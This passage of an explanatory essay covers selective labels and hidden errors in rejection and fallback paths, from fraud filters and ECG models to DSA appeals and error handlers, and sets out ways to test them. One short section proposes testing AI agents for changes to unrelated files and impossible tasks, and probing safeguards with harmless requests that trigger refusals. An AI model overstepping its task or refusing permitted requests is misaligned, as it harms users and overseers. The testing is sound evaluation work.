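Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test, and 100 of them have the disease. The test is positive for 60 of the sick people and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors then perform a biopsy on all 150 people with a positive result, but on only 85 of the 850 with a negative result. They find 4 more sick people in that second group. Judged only by the people who had a biopsy, the test appears to detect 60 of 64 cases, or 94%, when it actually detected 60 of all 100, or 60%.

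Begg and Greenes showed how to correct the figure. Their method counts each of the 85 people who had a biopsy after a negative result as ten people, so the 4 missed cases become 40, and the test caught 60 of 100 cases. This works if the doctors chose those people at random or for reasons recorded in the data. If they chose people who looked ill, and the data don't record that, the correction gives the wrong answer.

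Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning with *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In one of their examples, a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court, so it is hard to tell whether an algorithm would decide better. Their solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80, and cases are assigned to them at random. Researchers can use the algorithm to pick 10 more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, then compare how often the remaining 80 and the strict judge's 80 came back to court.

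The method gives no information about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. It also requires decision-makers who differ in leniency, so a bank that runs every payment through the same filter can't use it.

### Heart patients nobody tested

Selective labels can cause worse problems than lower accuracy. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The models learned from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, and predicted who would go on to have a stent or bypass surgery. Given one patient who had a stent or bypass and one who had neither, the models ranked the first patient higher 74% to 77% of the time.

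The researchers then applied the models to nearly 66,000 visits by patients whose doctors had ordered neither catheterization nor a stress test, and compared the rankings with who had a major cardiovascular event in the next 30 days. The models ranked a patient who had an event above one who didn't only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Doctors' choices about whom to test can reverse what a normal ECG predicts. A doctor rarely orders an invasive test for someone with a normal ECG unless something else is worrying, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with a high risk of disease. A model that uses only ECGs learns this pattern and applies it to untested patients, for whom a normal ECG is reassuring.

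To check this explanation, Schubert and colleagues trained separate models for different diagnoses, using ECGs from about 17,000 patients in Chongqing, China, and tested them on the same untested emergency patients. The models for three categories of heart attack still ranked the right patient higher 68% to 71% of the time. The model for unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG, did so only 31% of the time. Among the tenth of patients this model rated safest, 34.3% had a major event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% among the tenth it rated most at risk.

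Such events are an imperfect sign of missed disease, since patients can have them for other reasons. But the heart attack models predicted the same events fairly well, so the choice of outcome probably doesn't explain the reversal.

In simulations, the researchers also tried giving more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones. This worked only when the weights reflected both the information available to the model and the doctors' other reasons for testing. Begg and Greenes's correction has the same limitation, and hospitals often don't record those reasons.

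### Retraining keeps the mistake

Companies regularly retrain their models on recent cases, but this can preserve or worsen errors about the cases they reject. Suppose a bank's model estimates that 30% of payments to small foreign hotels are fraudulent, when the true figure is 1%, and the bank blocks them all. If the bank retrains the model only on completed payments, the new data contain no payments to such hotels, so nothing in the data corrects the estimate. If the bank also includes blocked payments and labels them as fraud, the estimate rises to 100%.

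Retraining tends to correct the opposite mistake, which is rating a risky kind of payment as safe. The bank lets those payments through, customers report the fraud, and the next version of the model is trained on the reports. Retraining therefore corrects a model that is too lenient more readily than one that is too strict, unless the bank deliberately lets some suspicious payments through.

Medical data often contain a similar error, because researchers record patients who had no test as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, give the example of heart disease, for which doctors test women too rarely. A model trained on such records may underestimate women's risk and recommend even fewer tests for them. Chang and Wiens replace the assumed "healthy" label with an estimate that accounts for how likely each patient was to be tested. In simulations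 and on a sepsis task, this reduced the bias without making the model less accurate overall. The method can't help with patients very unlike anyone the doctors tested.

Audits for discrimination can miss the problem too. A common standard, *equality of opportunity*, requires a bank to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. Suppose two groups each include 100 people who would repay, and the bank approves 90 in one group and 50 in the other. The bank sees repayments only from people it approved, so its records show approval rates of 90 out of 90 and 50 out of 50, with no gap between the groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap is always zero when calculated on accepted people alone.

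The bank could use another model to estimate whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. But Valdrighi and colleagues show that the estimated difference between two groups' repayment rates is then the true difference plus

*r*₁*e*₁ − *r*₂*e*₂,

where *r* is the share of a group that the bank rejects and *e* is the model's average error on those people. Suppose the groups are equally likely to repay, the bank rejects 60% of one and 20% of the other, and the model underestimates repayment among rejected people by 10 percentage points in both. The more often rejected group then appears 4 points less likely to repay, which makes the bank's harsher treatment of it look justified.

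### Why appeals don't fill the gap

Appeals show whether some rejections were wrong, but they seldom cover enough cases to establish the overall error rate. Suppose a company blocks 200,000 posts, users appeal 10,000 of the blocks, and the company overturns 5,000. If every appeal ruling is right, 5,000 blocks were wrong and 5,000 were right, but nobody knows whether the other 190,000 were right. The error rate could be anywhere from 2.5% (5,000 of 200,000) to 97.5% (195,000 of 200,000), so it would be a mistake to assume that half of all the blocks were wrong, or that only 5,000 were.

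In general, if there are *n* blocks, *a* appeals and *o* overturned decisions, the error rate lies between

*o*/*n* and (*n* − *a* + *o*)/*n*.

The distance between these limits is 1 − *a*/*n*, so it depends only on the share of blocks that users appeal. Overturning more decisions raises both limits by the same amount.

To narrow the range, the company would have to know how often wrongly blocked users appeal compared with rightly blocked ones. If wrongly blocked users are ten times as likely to appeal, about 9% of the blocks in this example are wrong. If both groups are equally likely to appeal, the figure is 50%, and if wrongly blocked users are half as likely, it is 67%. Wrongly blocked users have more reason to appeal because they have a better chance of winning. But a scammer with hundreds of accounts can appeal routinely, while a wrongly blocked user may not notice the block or may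 not want to send in a passport photo.

### What European appeals reveal

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's moderation decisions, first through the platform itself. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested this way. Those reversals corrected many mistakes, but the 30% corresponds to the 5,000 out of 10,000 in the example above. It covers only contested decisions, so it is not an error rate for moderation as a whole.

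TikTok's figures for the second half of 2025 allow a rough estimate of the share of its moderation actions that were wrong. TikTok reported about 259 million actions taken on its own initiative against content or accounts for breaking its terms (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*). It received 15.4 million complaints in the same period and reversed its decision in 46.2% of them, or about 7.1 million (Maynard, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*). If all the complaints concerned those actions and every ruling was right, between 3% and 97% of the actions were wrong. The lower figure assumes that every action that drew no complaint was right, and the upper figure assumes that every one was wrong.

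TikTok also reported that its automated moderation had a precision of 97.6%, which means that 2.4% of the items it flagged did not break the rules. That is slightly below the lower limit, which is 2.75% before rounding. The figures may cover different decisions, since users can also complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported. Trujillo and colleagues advise caution with all such data. For example, TikTok's entries in the EU's public database show only 169 million of these actions.

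YouTube's figures raise doubts about whether people who appeal are mostly innocent. YouTube reported a precision of about 86% for user content, so roughly 14% of flagged items were harmless, but it reversed only 9.6% of complaints. If both figures covered the same decisions and used the same standard, users who complained would have been more likely to have broken the rules than those who didn't. According to Maynard, YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months. Many may have been for spam, but the risk of suspension could discourage honest users from appealing.

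### When nobody can see the post

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content and may rule for the user by default if the content doesn't arrive within 30 days. Its *Transparency Report*, published in May 2026, records 7,378 default rulings from April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%) of the 2,907 cases it reviewed.

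The platforms would have been wrong in 88% of cases if we counted every default ruling as a mistake, and in 17% if they were right in all the default cases. So the share of wrong decisions is very uncertain, even in cases that people took to an independent body.

The 59% also combines opposite kinds of mistake, because users can complain about posts that a platform removed and about posts it left up.

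| Type of dispute | Total | Reviewed | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content removed | almost 1,800 decisions | almost 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | over 3,200 decisions | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | over 5,000 eligible disputes | under 150 | 35% |

For suspended accounts, the Centre could review fewer than 3% of eligible disputes. It asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but they sometimes say they can't find it, or send only the text of the user's profile. The 35% figure may therefore depend heavily on which cases the platforms chose to document. A platform that keeps better records of its sound decisions than of its careless ones would seem more accurate than it is.

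The Centre also excludes some subjects, including hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material. If Meta had banned someone in the EU over the same accusation as the former teacher in London, that person could not have used the Centre.

Appeals Centre Europe's later *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives a higher rate, with the Centre overturning 74% of the decisions it reviewed between October 2025 and September 2026. The rise may reflect a change in the kinds of cases reviewed rather than worse moderation. The number of disputes grew quickly, and fraud and scams became the most common subject from April. In the earlier report, the Centre had overturned 80% of decisions to leave up suspected scams, so a larger share of such cases would raise the average even if platforms made no more mistakes than before. The Centre requested more than 850 items from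 Google and received 2.

The reviewers can also be wrong. Users pay nothing, and the platform pays the dispute body whoever wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that these fees reward quantity over quality. All these limits depend on the assumption that every appeal ruling is right, which is too generous if the fees do have this effect.

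### Code that hardly ever runs

Some mistakes stay hidden because the code that makes them almost never runs. An *error handler*, for example, is code that runs only when something goes wrong, such as a full disk or a lost connection. Suppose an error occurs once in 10 million requests. A test of a million ordinary requests has only about a 10% chance of running the handler, but a service that receives a billion requests a day will run it about 100 times daily.

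In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing or processing data across many computers. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access. In 92% of those 48, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly.

Many of the faults were elementary. In about a third of the catastrophic failures, the error handler was empty, only logged a message, shut down far more than it needed to, or contained a note such as "TODO" where the programmer had meant to finish it. Simple tests of the handlers would have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

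Faults in code that runs all day get noticed and fixed early, so the ones that survive long enough to cause a disaster will mostly be in code that seldom runs, such as error handlers. The study therefore doesn't show that programmers are especially careless when they write error handlers. It also doesn't show that most error handlers are faulty, because it covered only systems that had failed.

A more recent outage at Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, followed the same pattern. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were protecting customers against a newly discovered security flaw when an internal testing tool interfered. They turned the tool off with a "killswitch", a mechanism for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems. The software skipped the rule as intended, but a later step still tried to read the rule's results and crashed because there were none.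 According to Cloudflare's incident report, the engineers had never used the killswitch on that type of rule before, and the fault had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers responsible for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

Procedures for helping wrongly rejected people can have the same weakness. Meta's employees use its apps every day and would quickly notice if they couldn't post a photo. They need the appeal button on a banned account much less often, which may be why some users found that it led to a blank page.

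### Counting every rejection as a success

A metric that counts every rejection as a success can hide false positives completely. Suppose a bank blocks 1,000 payments of £500 each, of which 800 are fraudulent, and announces that it has prevented £500,000 of fraud. The true figure is £400,000. The bank then makes its filter stricter and blocks another 1,000 payments of £500, of which only 100 are fraudulent. The announced figure doubles to £1 million, while the true one rises to £450,000. Blocked payments from honest customers account for £450,000 of the £500,000 increase in the announced figure.

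The American center that receives reports of child abuse images made this kind of error when it counted the San Francisco toddler as a potential new victim. The savings HMRC claimed from its child benefit scheme probably also include some money it withheld from eligible families who never replied. In both cases, discovering the mistake would have made the organization's figures look worse, so it had little incentive to look.

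Counting rejections is still useful for tasks such as planning how many reviewers to hire. Confirming each one can be expensive or impossible, but the bank could report separately the blocked transactions that customers confirmed as fraud, those they said were legitimate, and those nobody has checked. If the unchecked group grew fastest after a change to the filter, the bank would know it was too early to call the change a success.

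Organizations that help users can inflate their results in a similar way. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report that User Rights, a German dispute body where two of them work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. When User Rights needed to see restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. In cases that received a substantive legal review, the platform's assessment failed in 72.1%.

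The dispute bodies' decisions aren't binding, so even a correct ruling may change nothing for the user. User Rights therefore also measures how often complainants get what they asked for, such as the return of a deleted post. The figure was 69% for TikTok and below 7% for Meta's platforms.

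## How to test what happens to failed cases

An organization can look for hidden mistakes like these in five steps. First, it lists everything that can send a case into the failure branch and what happens there. Second, it sets off those triggers on purpose, and third, it sets off many at once. Fourth, it finds out how a random sample of real rejections would have turned out, and fifth, it scores the harm. It can take the first three steps before launch, while the system is still easy to change.

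### List the triggers and treatments

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, suits the first step. It treats accidents as failures of control, not just chains of broken parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes its four stages. A team names the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, maps who or what controls each process, works out how each control action could become unsafe, and looks for possible causes. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent, so a bank's map would include its call centre as well as its fraud filter. The losses can go beyond injuries, and *E-LENS* (2025) includes loss of fairness and of assets.

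The third stage is to ask whether a hazard could arise because an action is not taken, is taken, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts for the wrong length of time (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*). The table applies these standard questions to a bank's decision to block a card.

| The block | If the payment is genuine | If the payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't happen | No harm | The thief spends the money |
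| Happens | The customer can't pay for a hotel | The real cardholder has no card while abroad |
| Comes too early or too late | The customer has no time to answer the bank's text | The money has already gone |
| Ends too soon or lasts too long | The card stays blocked after the customer confirms the payment | The thief tries again, or the victim waits a week for a new card |

The last column is easy to overlook because the bank counts these cases as successes. The bank should then ask the same questions about lifting a block. Miss O's trouble with RBS came mostly from not getting the call she had asked for.

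*RL-STPA* (2026) describes STPA as a worst-case method, so it can show that a harm is possible but not how common it is. A team also can't list triggers it hasn't thought of. Engineers can find some of these by searching the software for every error code and rejection message. They can also count the cases that enter and leave the failure branch. If 10,000 entered last month and 9,200 left, the team should be able to account for the other 800.

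### Cause failures on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing errors to see how a system responds. Netflix made the idea famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to fix any problems. To test an AI agent, testers can fill its disk, revoke a password or break a tool, then check everything the agent changed, including files unrelated to its task. They should also make some tasks impossible, so that the agent's only good option is to stop and explain why.

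The test should cover everything that happens to a case after it fails. A bank could give testers a blocked card and a phone that can't send texts, send them abroad, and time how long they take to pay for dinner. This would probably have revealed Mrs C's problem with Barclays before it affected her. An AI company can send its model harmless requests that are likely to set off the safeguards, as Adiniaev and colleagues did with 500 health questions. The company should also record whether the user sees a notice and how good the replacement answer is.

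Testers can also stage emergencies for self-driving cars. They can put a dummy partly under a stopped car, where the laser sensors barely detect it, and check that the car stays still. They can also put a fire engine behind a stopped car and time how long the company takes to move the car out of the way. The same software needs to pass both tests, because a car that moves more readily does better on the second and may do worse on the first.

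Microsoft's design guidance on fallbacks warns that when a system hands a case to a person, the signal may come too late or go unnoticed, and the person may not know how to take over or what to do next. Its designers will rarely have these problems, so the testers should include people who have never seen the system.

It takes many passed tests to show that failures are rare. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A car that passes 300 staged collisions could still fail in up to about 1% of similar ones. The company would need about 30,000 passes to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Simulation makes that many runs practical, but somebody has to think to include a mislabelled map like the one in the Cruise crash.

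### Test many failures at once

A way of handling failed cases can work for one case but fail when hundreds arrive at once, as it did for Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout. A *load test* checks for this by sending many cases into the failure branch at the same time. For most failure branches, the limit is the number of people available, not computers.

Chatrath and colleagues found two language models almost equally accurate at clinical audits, but one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. If a hospital runs 1,000 audits a day and each review takes 15 minutes, the first model requires 98 hours of review a day and the second 74. A hospital with 80 hours available each day can keep up with the second model, but with the first it falls another 18 hours behind every day.

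Some impressive results depend on a lot of human work. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a model that reads images of the digestive tract. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 85% when it kept only the quarter of cases it was most confident about, and experts had to read the rest. The model still detected only 61% of the abnormal cases among those it kept. A clinic whose experts have time to read only half of the images can't use the model at this setting.

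Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling*, a screening system reached 100% accuracy by sending 53.58% of cases to counsellors, on the assumption that the counsellors were always right. If they were right 90% of the time, the system's accuracy would be about 95%, and if they were right 80% of the time, about 89%. The researchers also allowed for counsellor errors, but they assumed the error rates. A drill with real staff would measure those rates, including how much they rise when the queue is long.

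To avoid tuning a review policy to the test, Chatrath and colleagues also choose the policy on one set of cases, freeze it, and check it on cases they haven't used. If reviewers only accept or reject finished work, testers can replay saved runs. If a reviewer can intervene partway through, the agent's later steps will change, so testers have to run or simulate the task again. Freezing the policy helps little if the organization then deploys a different one, as HMRC did when it dropped the payroll check it had used in its pilot.

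A drill should simulate the largest event that the organization considers plausible and that would make many cases fail at once, such as a power cut or a faulty software update. The results should include how long the slowest tenth of cases wait. These waits will probably still be shorter than in a real emergency, which also ties up the phone network and the emergency services.

### Release a random sample

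Testers choose the cases in all of these tests, so the results don't show how many real rejections are wrong. Ordinary records don't show this either, because they include outcomes only for accepted cases, a problem known as selective labels. The most direct way to find out is to accept a small random share of the cases that would be rejected and track their outcomes.

Suppose a bank blocks 200,000 payments a year and releases 1% of the payments it would otherwise block, or 2,000. If 30% of these prove legitimate, the 95% margin of error is

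1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 2,000) ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 percentage points. The bank can then estimate that between 28% and 32% of its blocks are wrong. In the earlier example, with 200,000 blocks and 10,000 appeals, the possible range ran from 2.5% to 97.5%. The price is that the bank lets through about 1,400 frauds. It could release only 500 payments instead, which would let through about 350 frauds and double the margin to 4 points.

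The payments company Stripe has used this approach. Manapat explains it with invented figures in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. Suppose Stripe's model gives 100,000 of a million payments a fraud score above 50, the level at which it normally blocks them. Stripe lets a random 5% of these through, and 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 similar ones, so Stripe can estimate that the high-scoring group contained 80,000 frauds. If another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, the model detects 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Stripe can also give the released payments a weight of 20 when it retrains the model, so that the new version learns from cases the old one would have blocked.

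Manapat recommends releasing more of the payments that score just above 50, where the software is least certain, and very few of those near 100. This makes better use of a fixed budget for fraud losses. However, a released payment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments, so a single one can make the estimate jump. Stripe's first estimates were unstable for this reason. Fraudsters also retry declined cards, so Manapat suggests randomly releasing or blocking a customer's whole checkout session rather than each attempt.

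Lenders have run similar experiments. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted normally. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If that rate applied to the same pool of people, 16% to 27% of those it would have rejected would have repaid. Monedo's rejections were therefore mostly right, but treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter was the worst of the ten training methods the paper compared.

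A lender in Asia that normally rejected more than half of its applicants approved everyone for three weeks, making 5,999 loans of around $450 each, according to *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023). *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, studies what appears to be the same experiment. It estimates that among people who would repay, the lender's staff were about 10 percentage points more likely to approve women than men. The researchers could not have found this gap from records of accepted borrowers alone.

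Release can also harm the people it lets through. The Asian lender penalized borrowers who paid late, sent reminders to family and friends they had named as contacts, and reported defaulters to a government credit register. Someone who got a loan only because of the experiment could end up worse off than if the lender had turned them down. A lender could cancel those penalties afterwards for borrowers it would normally have rejected. If it announced this in advance, some of them might choose not to repay, which would distort the results.

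### When release is too dangerous

A platform can't republish suspected child abuse images to see what happens, and an AI company can't answer a random 1% of requests about making nerve agents.

In such cases, experts can review a random sample of rejections instead. The reviews should be blind because people often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong, as Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025). To blind the reviews, the platform mixes removed posts with posts it left up and doesn't tell the experts which are which. Two experts should judge each case separately, since frequent disagreement would suggest that the rule is unclear. The experts see only what is in the file, so the platform should include the user's explanation where it has one. Without it, an expert looking at the San Francisco father's photos would not have known that a nurse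 had asked for them.

Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers can also help estimate how rejected cases would have turned out. Suppose a bank assigns applicants at random to two loan officers. Of every 100 applicants, the lenient officer approves 80, of whom 12 default, and the strict officer approves 60, of whom 7 default. The 20 extra approvals bring 5 extra defaults, a rate of 25%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives a condition under which this is also the default rate for all applicants with similar records. The lenient officer's extra willingness to approve someone must be unrelated to risks that the records don't show. Chen and colleagues consider this condition too strong for many purposes, and it is doubtful here, since loan officers probably disagree most about borderline applicants. Without it, we can conclude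 only that between 12% and 32% of applicants would default if all were approved, because the 20 people the lenient officer rejected might all repay or all default.

Sometimes the outcome of a rejected case is visible elsewhere. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) checks how rejected loan applicants repaid other kinds of credit and finds that they defaulted more often than approved ones. This method misses people who couldn't borrow anywhere. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) follows up trades that an algorithm rejected, which is easier because market prices are visible whether or not anyone makes the trade.

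Statistical correction alone is the weakest substitute. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 loan applications, of which 169 defaulted, and concludes that what the correction is supposed to correct for can't be determined from the data. Without further assumptions, the share of all applicants who would have defaulted could be anywhere from 2% to 61%. Kozodoi and colleagues had more success with a method that fills in plausible outcomes for rejected applicants. On a scale of model performance where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method's estimates were typically off by 0.011, compared with 0.123 when they ignored rejected applicants. But they could check this only because the lender, Monedo, had approved some applicants at random.

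An organization that can't release cases may still be able to randomize how it treats them. HMRC could have immediately suspended payments for a random half of the families it flagged and written to the other half before suspending any payments, then compared the money saved with the hardship caused.

### Score the harm

Companies usually publish error rates without saying what the errors do to people. According to *How we built it*, Stripe's fraud filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and about 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If both figures describe the same payments, the filter wrongly blocks about as many payments as there are frauds, so about half of its blocks would be wrong even if it caught every fraud. That may be acceptable if the customer only has to enter a code, but not if they lose a flight.

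A better score adds up the harm to each wrongly treated person, which depends on the treatment and on the restoration time. It should also show how the harm is spread across groups. The table compares two invented, equally accurate fraud filters. With Filter A, every customer waits three days for a phone call. With Filter B, customers can confirm a payment in the bank's app, but those without the app wait for a letter.

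| Per 100,000 payments | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds missed | 50 | 50 |
| Genuine payments blocked | 200 | 200 |
| Restoration time for 180 customers with the app | 3 days | 1 hour |
| Restoration time for 20 customers without it | 3 days | 20 days |
| Average restoration time | 3 days | 2 days |
| Total harm at £10 a day | £6,000 | £4,075 |
| Total harm if each day after the first week costs £50 | £6,000 | £14,475 |

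Filter B is better if every day without the payment does the same harm, but much worse if long delays do more harm per day, for instance because the customer misses the rent. The bank doesn't need to know exactly how much more, because Filter A is better whenever each day after the first week costs more than about £17. The median restoration time would be misleading here, since it is one hour for Filter B even though 20 people wait nearly three weeks.

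Correctly rejected cases need a separate score. The cardholder whose card the bank rightly blocks also has to get home.

### Which groups get the harsher treatment

Letting a model abstain when it is unsure usually makes its remaining answers more accurate overall, but some groups can benefit less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In one task, the model judged how two sentences were logically related. When it answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst-off group of sentences and from 77% to 95% on the next worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. On photos of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-off group fell as the model abstained more.

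This happens because a model can be confidently wrong about some groups. In the chest X-ray dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients most need the diagnosis, since they may not have been treated. Abstaining on uncertain cases doesn't help them if the model labels them healthy with high confidence. Jones and colleagues largely avoided the problem by first training models to be about equally accurate for each group, but this requires knowing each example's group during training.

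A model can also abstain more often for some groups than for others. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured this with photos of birds against land or water. One model answered about 80% of cases overall, but its rate was 13.3 points lower for the group it answered least often. Using a different measure of confidence reduced the gap to 4.2 points but raised the error rate among answered cases by 2.3 points. On a second set of photos, the same change didn't narrow this model's gap and raised its error rate in the worst group by 5.4 points. Abstaining at random would also remove the gap, but it wouldn't help avoid errors. Sahoo and colleagues therefore check whether a method does better than adding random noise to the confidence scores.

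Abstention rates can be similar across groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which studies models that predict students' answers, the rates were between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but they varied by age, from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. The higher rate may help older students if abstention brings a teacher's attention, or hurt them if it brings a delay.

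An institution can also use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would prefer not to serve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of this deliberate deferral and recommends documenting fallback policies. An auditor could compare how long deferred people in different groups wait and how many eventually get the service.

### What the rules require

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further than most laws in regulating what happens to failed cases. Platforms have to give users reasons when they remove or demote a post, and give them at least six months to complain free of charge. They can't leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. They also have to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy, the number of decisions they reverse and the median time they take to decide complaints. But the Act doesn't require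 them to calculate error rates from a random sample of removals, or to measure the harm. The median time also leaves out everyone who never complains and, as with Filter B, can be short even when some people wait for weeks.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults. The technical solutions "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a fallback is allowed but not required. Human overseers must also be able to stop a system in a safe state, but the Act doesn't specify who it must be safe for. A strict regulator could act against a harmful fallback under the Act's broader duty to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk uses include credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and emergency triage. However, the credit-scoring entry excludes software that detects financial fraud, so a filter like the one that blocked Mrs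 C's card would probably escape these duties. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for the listed uses until December 2027 at the latest.

British equality law may apply to abstention even where no rule mentions it. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a lender's uncertainty threshold can discriminate unlawfully if it sends more applicants from some groups to slower and less consistent manual review. They think it is legally safer to show the loan officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, though they acknowledge that this may not improve the decisions.

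Vehicle standards are the most specific about what a machine should do when it fails. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in lane while a driver remains available. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must slow down, normally without braking hard, turn on its hazard lights and stop. ISO 26262, a standard for faults in vehicle electronics, recommends fault injection and rates hazards by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and whether people could avoid the harm. ISO 21448 covers cars that misjudge a scene although nothing is broken, as happened in the Cruise crash. These standards concentrate on injuries from the vehicle's own behaviour. They don't limit how long a stopped car may block an ambulance or specify how many remote staff a company needs.

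### Cost, secrecy and endless branches

Testing costs money. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that STPA takes a lot of expert work and that companies use it mainly where lives are at stake. A small online shop doesn't need a full analysis of its spam filter, but it could fill in a table like the one for the blocked card in an afternoon and send itself a few test messages. Larger organizations may even profit from testing. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender could raise its profit by about 8% if it took rejected applicants into account when deciding how many people to accept.

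An organization can publish most of the useful results without helping attackers. A thief gains little from knowing that wrongly blocked customers wait two days on average. The exact triggers are more sensitive, but the organization can show them to an auditor in confidence. Random release needs more care, because a fraudster who knows that a bank lets 1% of blocked payments through could send 1,000 and expect 10 to succeed. The bank can limit the damage by drawing lots once per customer instead of once per payment, and by never releasing large sums.

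Nobody can test every combination of triggers, because thirty triggers already make 435 possible pairs and real software has far more. But many triggers lead to the same few treatments. A robotaxi may have hundreds of reasons to stop but only three or four ways of stopping, so the company can test each way thoroughly in different places and traffic. It can then concentrate on combinations of triggers that share a cause, such as dark traffic lights and an overloaded phone network during a power cut. The system will use its default treatment for triggers that nobody foresaw, so that treatment should get the most testing.
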